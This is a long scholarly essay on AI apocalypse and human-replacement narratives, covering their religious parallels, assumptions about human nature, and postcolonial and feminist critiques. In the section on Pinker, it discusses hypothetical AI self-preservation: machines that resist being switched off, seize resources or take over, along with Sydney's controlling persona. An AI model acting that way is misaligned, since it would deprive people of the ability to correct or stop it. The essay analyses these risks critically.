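To judge whether a prediction is religious, how people behave when its date passes is a better test than whether they set one. Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their date and published their reasons, as an ordinary forecaster would. Someone who says Vinge was right because the means of creating superhuman intelligence existed unnoticed by 2023 is closer to the believers who said their predicted event had happened in heaven.

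Singler and Watts's remark that the goal always lies ahead is only partly true now. Machines that converse, write programs and prove theorems were once part of the goal, and they now exist. Geraci wrote in 2018 that Moravec's vision looked little closer than it had in the 1980s. That now looks wrong about what machines can do, but it still holds for uploading, since nobody has moved a human mind into a computer.

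### Descent, structure and function

People who call the AI apocalypse religious may mean that the story descends from religion, that it has the same structure as a religious story, or that it does for its believers what a religion does. These claims need different evidence, but a writer can easily establish one and assume the others.

To show that these stories *descend* from religious ones, a historian has to trace who read or heard what. Noble does this for the early scientists. Bernal took the title *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* from the three traditional enemies of the Christian soul, and Čapek ended his play with verses from Genesis. The evidence is weaker for Moravec, who first published his argument in the science fiction magazine *Analog* in 1978. His nearest influences, according to Geraci, were Arthur C. Clarke and other science fiction authors. Science fiction may have passed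 on Christian ideas, but a historian would have to trace that link too. The line of warnings from Butler to Vinge starts with Darwin's theory, not with scripture.

Lagerkvist and her colleagues say that none of the prophets they study explicitly connects himself with the biblical tradition, and they attribute the likeness to an unconscious collective memory. They may be right, but without an explicit connection their only evidence is the likeness itself, which shows only a similarity of structure.

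To show that a shared structure is significant, a scholar should choose the features in advance and look for them in stories with no religious ancestry. An evil present, an approaching end and a transformed world are easy to find. In 1967 the World Health Organization set out to rid the world of smallpox, an ancient disease that killed people everywhere, within ten years. That campaign had all three features, and the last natural case occurred in October 1977. More specific features, such as the return of the dead, are much stronger evidence. Moravec and Kurzweil share these with Revelation, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't.

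Whether the AI apocalypse has the *function* of a religion depends on its role in people's lives, so answering that requires fieldwork. Geraci borrows the phrase "authentic fake" from the historian of religions David Chidester to describe fraudulent practices that still serve a real religious function by giving people a sense of transcendence, a purpose and a community. He thinks transhumanism fits this description. But he relies on Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman, and by that definition Darwin's *The Descent of Man* would serve a religious function too.

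Singler attended a conference of about sixty people, mostly male students, held by a philosophical society at an old British university. One speaker told the audience that they had a strong ethical duty to use technology to abolish suffering. The society was searching for a single rule to guide all ethical decisions. When Singler remarked in a discussion group that this sounded rather like religious talk about God as the ground of morality, the members strongly denied it.

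Her other case is an argument posted in 2010 on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. A member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish, in simulation and perhaps forever, everyone who had known it was possible and not helped to create it. The prospect of punishment would push people to build it sooner. The argument became known as Roko's Basilisk, after the monster that kills anyone who sees it, because only people who had heard the argument were in danger. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Several members said they recognized the idea from Sunday school.

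Roko's post put back the judge whom the other AI prophecies leave out, along with eternal punishment. It appeared on a forum where 84 per cent of those who answered a question about religion in a 2016 survey had no religious views. A few people were evidently afraid, but we can infer little from this about the thousands of researchers who think extinction is possible and lead ordinary working lives. Their belief may be more like an engineer's worry about a bridge. Finding out would require observing them as closely as Singler observed the students, and comparing them with people who worry about other dangers, such as pandemics.

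Even if all three claims were true, the forecast might still be right, since religious origins don't refute it any more than fictional ones do. Miller's prophecy and the smallpox campaign had much the same form, but the prophecy failed and the campaign succeeded. People can also find purpose and company in a belief that is accurate.

Geraci thinks the parallel at least makes the forecasts less likely, because "no apocalyptic vision of the future has yet come true". The strength of this argument depends on which track record one uses. Engineers' extrapolations of measured trends have often been wrong, but they have succeeded much more often than religious prophecies of the end, none of which has come true. Kurzweil's date for human-level machines is arguably an extrapolation of this kind, while his expectation of eternal life has no such record behind it. Classifying his whole forecast as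 either prophecy or engineering therefore largely decides in advance how likely it seems.

### The pope's reply

The Catholic Church, whose Bible includes Revelation, has now given its own answer. In May 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), the pope's first encyclical, or teaching letter to the Church, addressed "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended its presentation at the Vatican, and the pope publicly accepted Olah's invitation to "walk together".

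He returned to the subject on 30 October, when he received scientists attending a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life had organised with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) began by saying that the future of AI is not predetermined. It depends on human choices, so people are responsible for guiding its uses, changing them and, when necessary, refusing them. This contradicts Moravec's rolling boulder and Sutton's four steps, which both treat the end as certain, a feature Geraci thought they had inherited from the ancient apocalypses.

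The pope also said that machines are tools, not persons. Quoting his encyclical, he said that they have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't know from within what love, work or friendship means. He warned that giving them rights could hide human responsibility and leave injured people facing an entity without a face. If he is right that machines have no inner life, those that replaced humanity would not be its heirs, and the world would be George Eliot's silent planet. But he gave no argument that machines lack an inner life, and someone who thinks a future machine might be conscious would want one.

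The pope also said that humans must keep control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, and he discussed the sharing of AI's benefits and the need for international institutions to put known ethical principles into practice. He asked for independent oversight, but none of his five considerations was about extinction or the Last Judgement. At the same meeting the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and admit there is a high probability that everyone on Earth will die if they succeed.

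The Church's silence about the Last Judgement here doesn't disprove Geraci's theory, since a church may not recognise its own ideas after other people have reworked them. The pope also didn't rule on whether Russell's forecast is true. According to a passage of the encyclical quoted in 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*, the Church does not claim to offer a definitive opinion on very specific questions and encourages honest debate among experts.

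## What do these stories assume human beings are?

Leo XIV and Hans Moravec could agree about what machines will be able to do and still disagree about machines replacing humanity, because they have different ideas of what a human being is.

Most stories about the end of man rest on unstated assumptions about what human beings are. Five are common: that intelligence makes us human and ranks species, that a mind can leave its body, that whatever is cleverer will dominate, that people are worth what they can do, and that evolution is a ladder with a rung above us. Few stories depend on all five, and some of the most frightening depend on hardly any.

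### Intelligence and rank

Some of these stories assume that intelligence is what makes humans human, and that a species with more of it ranks higher. In a letter of 1863, Samuel Butler placed humans above horses and dogs because of human intellect, so machines with something better could keep humans as pets. In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". They added that creating AI might be the last great event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. Some 8,000 people signed an open letter that repeated the claim about civilisation.

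In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) replies that for most of the last two thousand years people would have thought this plainly false. Aristotle did hold that reason marks some people out to rule and others to obey. But Christian Europe valued piety more, and its kings claimed power by birth or from God. In the eighteenth century, people valued hard work and thrift more than cleverness. Even Francis Galton, who set out in 1869 to show that mental ability is hereditary, thought that achievement also took zeal and hard work.

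In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised a set of short tests to find children who needed special teaching. He didn't mean them to rank everybody else, but American psychologists turned them into a scale of inborn ability. During the First World War they tested about 1.75 million army recruits. Several of these psychologists belonged to the eugenics movement and used the scores to argue about who should have children or enter the country. One of them, Carl Brigham, later admitted that his conclusions about inherited racial differences were baseless.

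The historian Kevin Donnelly thinks this narrowing of the human being made AI possible. In *The Descent of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he follows four centuries of attempts to study people with the methods of physics, including the statistician Adolphe Quetelet's "average man". None of these sciences could predict what people would do, so their supporters simplified people until the theories fitted them better. Donnelly argues that machines could then imitate the simplified person.

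Donnelly also shows how vague the idea of a human level is. In interviews published in 2018, the writer Martin Ford asked leading AI experts when machines would reach it, but by Donnelly's account nobody defined it. Ray Kurzweil and the businessman Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine could pass for a human being, under rules of nearly two thousand words. The rules required three human competitors but did not specify what sort of people these should be, even though a bored clerk might be easier for a machine to imitate than a mystic or a child.

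Donnelly is right that "human level" has no fixed meaning, but his history explains today's machines less well. Those machines learn from enormous amounts of writing by all sorts of people, not from a social scientist's model of the average person. Some outdo specialists in parts of mathematics, without anyone having made the mathematics easier for them. Cave takes no position on whether intelligence tests measure something real, and a concept's ugly history doesn't show that it refers to nothing. The ability to work out how to reach a goal exists, comes in degrees and often brings power. But we don't think cleverness makes a person more human or gives them a better right to rule, and it's hard to see why it would give a machine that right.

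### The pattern and the jelly

Moravec wrote that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, not the machinery that supports it. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly," he concluded, in a passage quoted on the blog Pirates and Revolutionaries (2009). In his supporting thought experiment, a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, layer by layer, until the skull is empty and the patient is in the computer. Before the surgeon removes each layer, the patient can press a button to switch between the simulation and the living tissue and check that the two feel the same.

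In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles asks how people came to believe that a mind could be separated from its body. She starts with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge reads typed answers without seeing who is typing, so intelligence becomes a matter of handling symbols. At about the same time, Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener defined information without reference to whatever carried it. This made it easy to imagine information as "a kind of bodiless fluid" that could flow from one container to another. Hayles objects that what thinking is like depends on the body that does it. A frightened person has a racing heart and wants to run, and a list of the facts that frightened them leaves most of this out.

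A defender of Moravec can answer that the computer could simulate the heart too, and Hayles hasn't shown that this is impossible. But her objection makes the job much larger. It also counts against Moravec's hope that uploaded minds would eventually do without bodies, since minds without bodies might soon have little in common with ours.

Copying raises a separate problem. Suppose the surgeon made the simulation without touching the brain. The patient would get out of the chair, and somebody with the same memories would be in the computer. If the process is all that matters, both have an equal claim to be the patient. But the one in the room would take little comfort in the other's survival if the surgeon were about to kill him. This difficulty is easy to miss in Moravec's procedure because it destroys each layer of the brain as it goes. Derek Parfit thought we should accept the odd result,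 since what matters is that somebody continues our memories and character, even if that person is not strictly us. Those who agree with him can regard uploading as survival, while others will think the patient dies and is replaced by a close copy.

Hayles's *Bacteria to AI* (2025) develops a theory of mind that covers bacteria, plants, animals, humans and some forms of AI. According to Disintegrator's podcast *LONGUE DURÉE II Pt. 1 (w/ N. Katherine Hayles)* (2026), she holds that language models simulate natural language, and that their world overlaps with ours enough for communication but differs from it greatly. On this view, a machine could have a mind unlike ours. This weakens the successionist's claim that the human spirit will live on in systems trained on human writing, because those systems have only the writing and not the bodily lives it describes.

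### The cleverer side wins

The economist Edoardo Campanella (2024) opens an article on the risks of AI with what people in the field call the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human line. Humans developed bigger brains and came to dominate the world, while gorillas stayed much as they were. The worry is that AI will come to dominate humans in the same way. Richard Sutton's argument that the most intelligent things will gain power over time also relies on the premise that whatever is cleverer will dominate.

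The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, argues that the fear of machines taking over confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In humans, reasoning comes with a wish to beat rivals and gather resources because natural selection is competitive. Pinker sees no reason to expect the same wish in a machine that people designed.

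Another fear is that a machine might destroy us by accident while pursuing a goal we gave it, such as making paperclips. Pinker thinks this story refutes itself, because its engineers are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and the machine can rearrange atoms but can't understand a simple request.

The first half of Pinker's case is strong against Radius and Skynet, but it doesn't answer Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. As Russell points out, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it once somebody has turned it off. Its reason to seek control comes from the task, not from primate rivalry. The second half overlooks the distinction Pinker has just made between intelligence and goals. A confidence trickster robs his victim by understanding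 exactly what the victim wants. If intelligence and goals are separate, a machine could likewise understand perfectly well what we meant without having any goal of doing it.

Pinker's claim that machines lack our rivalries is also less certain than when he made it. He described AI systems as idiot savants that couldn't move beyond the problems people had set them. Today's systems are far more general, largely because they learned to predict human writing, which is full of jealousy and ambition. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book on intelligence, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas calls dominance hierarchy a trick that helps "half-clever monkeys" of one species avoid constant fights, and thinks it makes little sense between species. But he concedes that a chatbot can model possessive and controlling behaviour. Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's chatbot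 that became notorious in 2023, could be both. He says people have reason not to want such behaviour in systems whose actions can have lasting effects.

Agüera y Arcas denies that intelligence is the relentless maximising of one quantity, though he would accept the fear of extinction if it were. People don't behave that way, as the psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969, when his subjects chose between gambles in ways that no single scale of value could explain. This weakens the argument about goals but doesn't refute it. A machine that pursues several goals in moderation has less to gain from seizing the planet, but it may still have reason to avoid being switched off.

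Pinker's best remaining point is that a clever machine is helpless unless people give it control of factories, power and networks. His advice about an all-powerful machine is "Don't build one", which is also what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares advise. Cleverness doesn't produce domination by itself, because the machine would also need goals that conflict with ours and the means to act on them. Humans have tried much harder to defeat rats than gorillas, yet rats are doing well. We harmed gorillas without setting out to outrank them, by hunting them and clearing the forest for other purposes.

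### Worth and work

In *R.U.R.*, Dr Gall says that people have become superfluous because the robots do everything they used to do. He assumes that people are worth what they can do, so a better worker makes them obsolete. The philosopher Günther Anders thought that whole societies had come to believe this about themselves.

Anders wrote *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), long known in English as *The Obsolescence of Man*, after fourteen years as a refugee in the United States. It first appeared in English in December 2025 (Progressive Geographies, *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human*, 2025). One of its starting points is a visit to a technology exhibition in California in 1942. Whenever a complicated machine started to work, Anders's companion lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back, as though ashamed of how clumsy they were beside it.

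Anders called this *Promethean shame*, after the Titan who stole fire for human beings. Grigenti's *Günther Anders* describes it as the shame people feel at the embarrassingly high quality of the things they have made. Anders thought people were ashamed of having been born instead of manufactured. An engineer can redesign a machine, but the body stays much as it was. When a light bulb burns out, an identical one can replace it, but nothing can replace a person who dies in the same way. Moravec's plan to move the mind into better hardware, with spare copies, would fix both defects, and Anders would surely have regarded it as a symptom of this shame.

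He dedicated the book to his father, William Stern, the psychologist who coined the term "intelligence quotient" and spent much of his career defending the idea of the person against a psychology that treated people as things. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) explains that Stern considered this treatment a scientific mistake. His son thought it reflected the way people actually treated one another, as Stern learned when the Nazis drove him out of Germany.

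Anders also described a *Promethean gap* between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. People could build a hydrogen bomb, but they couldn't picture its effects or properly mourn the hundreds of thousands it might kill. He therefore feared two endings at once, one in which the bomb killed everyone and another, already under way, in which people remade themselves to suit their machines. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* extends the idea to ChatGPT and even spell checkers, which people defer to almost automatically because they think the software is more accurate.

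It is hard to know how common this shame is. Anders wrote that people deny it because admitting it would make them blush, and he called anyone who looks at a computer with pride a clown, so little evidence could count against him. Dawsey, writing as a Marxist, objects that Anders blames mechanisation and neglects the owners of the machines. Alberto Toscano makes a similar criticism in *The Promethean Gap*, tracing the gap to capital's tendency to replace living labour with machinery. Anders had already answered this kind of objection by calling it absurd to separate a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. That is true of the bomb, which kills both classes, but an owner may gain from automation while the worker loses a living.

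A defender of Gall's assumption could point out that employers do pay people for what they can do. But a thing is obsolete only for a purpose. A typewriter becomes obsolete when the people who type have something better, and human beings are the ones whose purposes are at stake. Few people think that babies or retired miners are worthless because they produce nothing. A narrower and more worrying claim is still plausible, which is that people who are no longer needed can't go on strike, and may find it harder to make anyone with power look after them.

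### The next rung

Butler proposed that machines come after animals as animals came after plants. J. D. Bernal called normal man a dead end, and Larry Page reportedly spoke of digital life as the next step. All three picture evolution as a ladder, with each new form ranking above the last and replacing it.

Biologists describe evolution as a branching tree. Chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors, and today's bacteria have been evolving for as long as we have. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants in a particular place, which can mean losing abilities, as cave fish lost their eyes and tapeworms lost their guts. Butler's own example undermines his argument, since animals didn't replace plants and would soon starve without them.

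Still, something like progress does occur. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution, including the origin of complex cells, of animals and plants, and of human societies with language. In each, smaller units that used to reproduce on their own combined into a larger unit, divided the work and developed new ways to pass on information. Agüera y Arcas thinks AI is another such transition, though the 1995 list ends with language. He points out that the older forms usually survived. Complex cells did not replace bacteria, and social insects did not replace solitary ones.

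Agüera y Arcas offers this as a reason to expect partnership with AI, but it is only partly reassuring. The bacteria that became part of complex cells can no longer live alone, and he notes that nobody calls battery chickens big winners just because there are so many of them. Species also go extinct all the time, often because of newcomers, even though evolution is not a ladder from lower to higher. Biology gives no reason to think that the survivor is better in any sense except that it survived.

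### Taking a prophecy apart

A typical replacement prophecy, put together from Moravec, Sutton and John W. Campbell's character Roal, might have these premises:

1. People will build machines far more intelligent than themselves.
2. Whatever is cleverer will dominate.
3. Intelligence makes humans human and ranks species.
4. A mind is a pattern that can leave its body.
5. People are worth what they can do.
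6. Evolution is a ladder with a next rung.

The prophet concludes that the machines will kill us, that humanity will live on in them, and that we ought to let this happen. We can test these conclusions by assuming that the machines do arrive and removing the other premises one at a time.

| Premise removed | Machines will kill us | Humanity will live on in them | We ought to let it happen |
|---|---|---|---|
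| The cleverer dominate | Needs a narrower claim about goals and power | Unaffected | Survives, but we would have to bring it about |
| Intelligence ranks species | Unaffected | Weaker, since a clever machine isn't human just because it is clever | Weaker, resting mainly on the machines' usefulness |
| A mind is a pattern | Unaffected | Falls | Weaker, since people would be giving up their lives for strangers |
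| People are worth what they can do | Unaffected | Unaffected | Weaker, resting mainly on the machines' rank |
| Evolution is a ladder | Unaffected | Unaffected | Weaker, since nature no longer recommends it |

Only one of the five assumptions matters to the prediction that machines will kill us, and the prediction needs only a weaker version of it. Domination alone wouldn't be enough, since a dominant machine might let us live. The prediction comes true if somebody builds a machine able to defeat us, its goals conflict with our survival, and nobody corrects it in time. None of these conditions is about what human beings are. The plague in Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* kills nearly everyone without being cleverer than people, worth more, or higher on a ladder of beings. Critics who show that a prophecy rests on a crude idea of intelligence may have explained why people find it gripping, but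 to refute it they still need arguments about the machines.

The claim that machines ought to succeed us needs much more. Without the assumptions about rank and usefulness, the prophecy contains no reason to think the machines are better than us. A successionist could instead use Derek Shiller's argument that artificial creatures might have better lives, but that depends on whether they have lives at all. Even with all five assumptions, the conclusion still needs the rule behind Shiller's argument, that better lives may replace worse ones, which most people reject.

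## Who counts as "man" when man ends?

Anyone who promises that humanity will survive in its machines needs a definition of humanity. Philosophers in Paris were arguing about such definitions in the 1960s, when some announced the "end of man", meaning the end of one idea of the human being. Later writers asked which people had ever fit that idea, and some have since asked the same question about stories of AI.

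### Man as an invention

In *The Order of Things* (1966), Foucault calls man "an invention of recent date" and "perhaps" one nearing its end. By "man" he means human beings understood as both the thing studied and the one who studies. Before about 1800, he argues, European scholars studied living things, wealth and language by sorting them into tables, and the person doing the sorting had no place in the table. The new sciences of biology, economics and philology then gave life, labour and language long histories of their own. Human beings now appeared as creatures who live, work and speak under laws they did not make, and who also discover those laws. A linguist, for example, has to use a language she didn't choose to describe its rules. Foucault dates the arrival of "man" to the time of the economist David Ricardo, the linguist Franz Bopp and the anatomist Georges Cuvier, whose list of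 extinct species had helped to make human extinction thinkable.

Foucault thought that man might disappear, just as he had appeared. Psychoanalysis, linguistics and ethnology, the comparative study of societies, explained people's behaviour through structures they are mostly unaware of, and could do so without mentioning man. If the arrangement of knowledge that had produced man broke up, he would vanish "like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea". Just before this famous phrase, however, Foucault describes such thoughts as questions that nobody can yet answer. He saw language gaining ground as man faded, and by language he meant linguistics and the experimental writing of Antonin Artaud and Raymond Roussel. Readers who now think of machines that write are adding something he did not have in mind.

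Jacques Derrida doubted that philosophers could easily get rid of man. His lecture *The Ends of Man* (1972), which he gave in New York in October 1968, relies on the double meaning of "end" as a finish and a purpose. In Derrida's reading of G. W. F. Hegel, man reaches his end when consciousness rises above him, which both cancels and completes him. Derrida finds a similar movement in thinkers who believed they had left man behind but brought him back in an improved version. Martin Heidegger, for instance, objected to humanism because it did not rate humanity highly enough.

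Derrida's argument fits the successionists closely, though he does not discuss robots in the lecture. Moravec hoped for a "worthy successor", and Bernal promised a mechanical being with "all of the spirit" of the old one. For both of them, the end of humanity is also its fulfilment. Each proposes to carry over the part of humanity he already considered important, which was knowledge for Moravec and the scientific intellect for Bernal, though people with other ways of life might have chosen differently.

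Derrida also points out that Immanuel Kant wanted the moral law to hold for every rational being but could cite only one example of such a being, man. A reasoning machine might be a second. Kant's principle would then forbid people and the machine to treat each other merely as means, so it doesn't support the view that a more rational being has the right to replace us.

Derrida's lecture ends with the question "But who, we?" He began it by remarking that an international conference on man would have no meaning in much of the world. He suspected that the West's interest in a universal man was partly an attempt to master that difference, but he did not say who belonged to the "we."

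### One kind of human

In *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, the Jamaican writer and theorist Sylvia Wynter (2003) starts from Foucault's passage about the recent invention of man. She argues that the conquest of the Americas and the enslavement of Africans made this invention possible. On her account, Europeans have changed their model of the human being twice since the Middle Ages, and each model classed some people as falling short of it.

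| Period | The model human being | People who fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Medieval Latin Europe | The true Christian | Heretics, infidels and idolaters |
| Renaissance to the eighteenth century | The rational subject of a state, which Wynter calls "Man1" | Indigenous Americans and enslaved Africans, whom Europeans called irrational |
| Nineteenth century onwards | The biologically superior Westerner, or "Man2" | Colonised peoples, and above all people of African descent, whom Europeans called less evolved |

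Wynter uses "overrepresentation" to describe how the Western middle class presents its own way of being human as if it were the human itself, so that whatever is good for that class looks good for the species. She wants this "Man" to end for the sake of the people it leaves out, whereas Moravec was content for humans to disappear as long as their culture survived.

Some of Wynter's scheme is older than the dates suggest. One of her examples, the sixteenth-century Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, compared the difference between Spaniards and indigenous Americans to the difference between men and monkeys, and took much of his theory from Aristotle's defence of slavery. Other societies have also kept their word for "human being" for themselves. But the effects Wynter describes are well documented, from the legal arguments for conquest to the intelligence scores that American eugenicists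 used against immigrants. Prophets of replacement now place machines above man on a ladder that used to rank several kinds of human being, with Europeans at the top.

Mary Shelley's last man thinks this way too. Albernaz points out in *Without Task* that the narrator introduces England as a speck on the globe that outweighs larger countries in "the scale of mental power", and later calls it "the triumph of man".

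Some peoples survived the deaths of their supposed last members. James Fenimore Cooper published *The Last of the Mohicans* in the same year as Shelley's novel, but the Mohicans are still a nation, with a reservation in Wisconsin. When an Aboriginal woman named Truganini died in Tasmania in 1876, newspapers called her the last Tasmanian, though thousands of people on the island today have Aboriginal ancestors. H. G. Wells repeated the mistake in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), where he used the supposed extermination of the Tasmanians to ask what right his readers had to complain about the Martians. His comparison was unusually honest about European conquest, but the mistake was convenient for the conquerors, because a government that believes a people has died out sees nobody to negotiate with about land.

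### Upgrade or escape

Zylinska's *The End of Man: A Feminist Counterapocalypse* (2018) applies this kind of criticism to Silicon Valley. The short, deliberately ironic book is mainly about the Anthropocene, the period in which human activity has altered the planet. (Geologists voted in 2024 against making it an official epoch, but the term is still widely used.) AI is one of several topics in the book, along with climate change, rockets to Mars and the nationalist politics of 2016.

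In *The End of Man, One More Time*, Zylinska conjectures that the renewed interest in robots and AI is a response, perhaps an unacknowledged one, to planetary troubles such as climate change and the loss of species. On this view, people will listen to anyone who offers a way out if the Earth is becoming hard to live on.

In Zylinska's account, technologists offer an upgrade or an escape. Harari's *Homo Deus* describes a future in which people treat death as a "technical glitch" and engineer themselves into something like gods. Elon Musk proposes escape to Mars. He told a congress in Mexico in 2016 that he wanted to settle a million people there within forty to a hundred years, and that the first travellers must be "prepared to die". Politicians offer walls instead. Zylinska borrows the term "encystment" from Stanisław Lem, who used it for a civilisation that seals itself inside an artificial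 shell when it can no longer cope with the world outside, and applies it to closed borders and Brexit.

All three offers promise to rescue the same figure, whom Zylinska calls the White Christian Man. In her account, he has long been the main character in the West's history. He separated himself from nature, women and other peoples, and now that his position is less secure, he mistakes the loss for the end of the world. She says her "end of man" is a diagnosis of a political condition, and an opportunity, rather than a prediction that a species will die out. She also denies that the book is an attack on men. It discusses the high suicide rate among young men and the men whom the new economy has put out of work, and she adds that a world run by women would not guarantee a happy ending.

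Her alternative starts from precarity, meaning life without a promise of stability. She takes the idea largely from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who studied matsutake mushroom pickers in Oregon's forests. The pickers include immigrants from Cambodia and Laos and white Americans who have left regular employment. The mushrooms depend on tree roots, the pickers depend on the mushrooms, and the trade depends on buyers in Japan, where matsutake are a delicacy. Zylinska concludes that vulnerability to others is the ordinary human condition, and that we should ask how to live together in "good enough" worlds instead of waiting for a saviour. She objects to treating technology as salvation, but not to technology itself.

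Her conjecture about the cause is weak. Butler wrote about mechanical successors in 1863, and Good feared extermination by machines during the Cold War, so the story arose without the climate crisis. Her claim that people usually present the end of man as an upgrade or an escape is right about Kurzweil and Moravec, but not about Yudkowsky and Soares, who offer neither and want AI development to stop. The ethics of shared vulnerability is also very general. It gives readers good reason to distrust the escape plans of the rich, but little guidance on what a government should do about a company building something dangerous.

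### Slaves who look like masters

Fictional robots began as forced labourers, since Čapek took the word from the labour of serfs, and many robot stories centre on a revolt. In *The Sound of Culture* (2016), the literary scholar Louis Chude-Sokei connects such stories with slavery, tracing the association of Black people with machines through minstrel shows, Victorian fiction (including Butler's) and twentieth-century writing about computers. Slaveholders treated people as equipment and lived in fear that those people would revolt, so the plot of the robot revolt existed long before anyone could build a robot.

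Chude-Sokei's evidence is literary and historical, and it is better at showing that the two kinds of story belong together than at proving that one produced the other. Čapek's serfs were European, and he explained his play in terms of factories and modern science. Butler's letter of 1863 doesn't mention the Māori. But it appeared in a settlers' newspaper a month before British troops invaded the Waikato, when many settlers said that the Māori were dying out before a superior race. In it, Butler told those settlers that they would one day be the inferior race themselves. We can only guess whether he intended the parallel.

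If the idea of the robot comes from slavery, it is odd that so many robots look White. Cave and Dihal (2020) try to explain this in *The Whiteness of AI*. They start with other researchers' experiments, which show that people readily assign a race to a machine. Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues recoloured pictures of a humanoid robot to match the skin of Black and White people. Between 53 and 70 per cent of participants gave the robot the race that matched its colour, and only 7 to 20 per cent chose "does not apply". In a video game where players had to shoot only armed targets, they showed much the same bias against robots coloured as Black as against Black people.

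Cave and Dihal base their claim that AI is usually White on products, films such as *The Terminator*, *Blade Runner* and *Ex Machina*, and two Google image searches from April 2020. Among the top results for "artificial intelligence", two pictures showed human hands, both White, and two showed humanoid robots, both white in colour.

Cave and Dihal argue that designers and directors make AI White because their culture associates intelligence, professional work and power with White people. A White robot servant also lets a prosperous household enjoy its leisure without meeting the women of colour who would otherwise do the cleaning. And when White audiences imagine something superior taking over, they write, those audiences cannot imagine it as Black. Cave and Dihal find it insufficient to say that White designers copy themselves without thinking, because White science fiction writers have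 often made their aliens look like other races. Ming the Merciless, the emperor in *Flash Gordon*, is a caricature of an East Asian tyrant.

The experiments are solid evidence that people see race in robots. The evidence about how AI usually looks is much thinner, because four pictures are a tiny sample, the films were not chosen at random, and white plastic is also the normal material for kettles and washing machines. Cave and Dihal describe their methods as qualitative and say that their explanations need further investigation. Their last claim cannot be broadened to say that White people are unable to imagine a superior being of any race they look down on, since Sax Rohmer's Fu Manchu, a Chinese criminal of overwhelming intellect, frightened and delighted British and American readers from 1913 onwards.

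Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objects to Cave and Dihal on the grounds that AI is essentially the automation of mathematics and logic. This is beside the point, since they were writing mainly about how people picture and present AI. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, asked for more attention to gender and to the many ways in which AI can be White. Cave and Dihal (2021), in *Race and AI*, answered that this variety is part of the problem, because White characters can play any sort of human being while characters of colour have to stand for their group. *Ex Machina* fits this later argument better than their first one. Its inventor has built robots who look East Asian and Black as well as White, but one of them is a servant who never speaks, he keeps others in closets, and the one who outwits him and walks free is White. Counting which robots get which parts across many films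 could test the later claim.

### Does everyone tell this story?

These critics write mainly about the West, and mostly in English. Geraci contrasted Western expectations with Japanese ones, and could say only that other approaches were "possibly" common elsewhere. *Imagining AI* (2023), an essay collection edited by Cave and Dihal, covers much more of the world. In it, Bing Song argues that thinkers in China have been less frightened of AI because Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions do not set humans so far above everything else. This explanation is plausible, but like Geraci's theory about Shinto, it is based on a single country.

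Comparative work of this kind comes with a warning against national stereotypes, such as the contrast between Japanese people who love robots and Americans who fear them. Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, a kindly robot child of the 1950s, is usually cited as evidence that Japanese people love robots. But Tezuka also drew *Phoenix: Future* in the late 1960s, in which computers rule the last human cities, quarrel and start a nuclear war that destroys them all. An immortal man then waits billions of years for life to evolve again. He is as lonely as Shelley's last man, but humanity's extinction is part of a cycle, as it was for Xenophanes and the Stoics.

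These cultures also don't provide independent evidence, because a Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.* in 1924 and Hollywood films have since gone nearly everywhere. Independent evidence has to come from stories that predate such contact. In the Chinese classic *Liezi*, a craftsman shows a king an artificial man who sings, dances and winks at the royal concubines. The king is furious until the craftsman takes the figure apart to prove that it is made of leather and wood. Like the early golem, this artificial man is a marvel and a nuisance but poses no threat to humanity.

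The evidence so far suggests that artificial people are an old and widespread idea, while the idea that they will inherit the Earth took shape in industrial Europe and spread from there. But historians may have found that pattern partly because they searched mainly in English, which makes them likely to conclude that English speakers had the idea first. Taylor and Dorin drew mostly on English-language sources, and Muehlhauser's timeline follows authors whom English speakers could read.

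### A threat to everybody

Even if Wynter, Zylinska, and Cave and Dihal are right about everything, a machine able to kill every human being would be just as dangerous, and showing who first told the story would not stop it. About three-quarters of the people it killed would be in Asia and Africa, and most of them would belong to the groups that Wynter says "Man" left out. Wynter's own aim, the well-being of the whole species, requires the species to survive. Zylinska similarly calls environmental collapse a "great leveller" because the rich would go down with the poor, and she detects a certain malicious pleasure in the thought.

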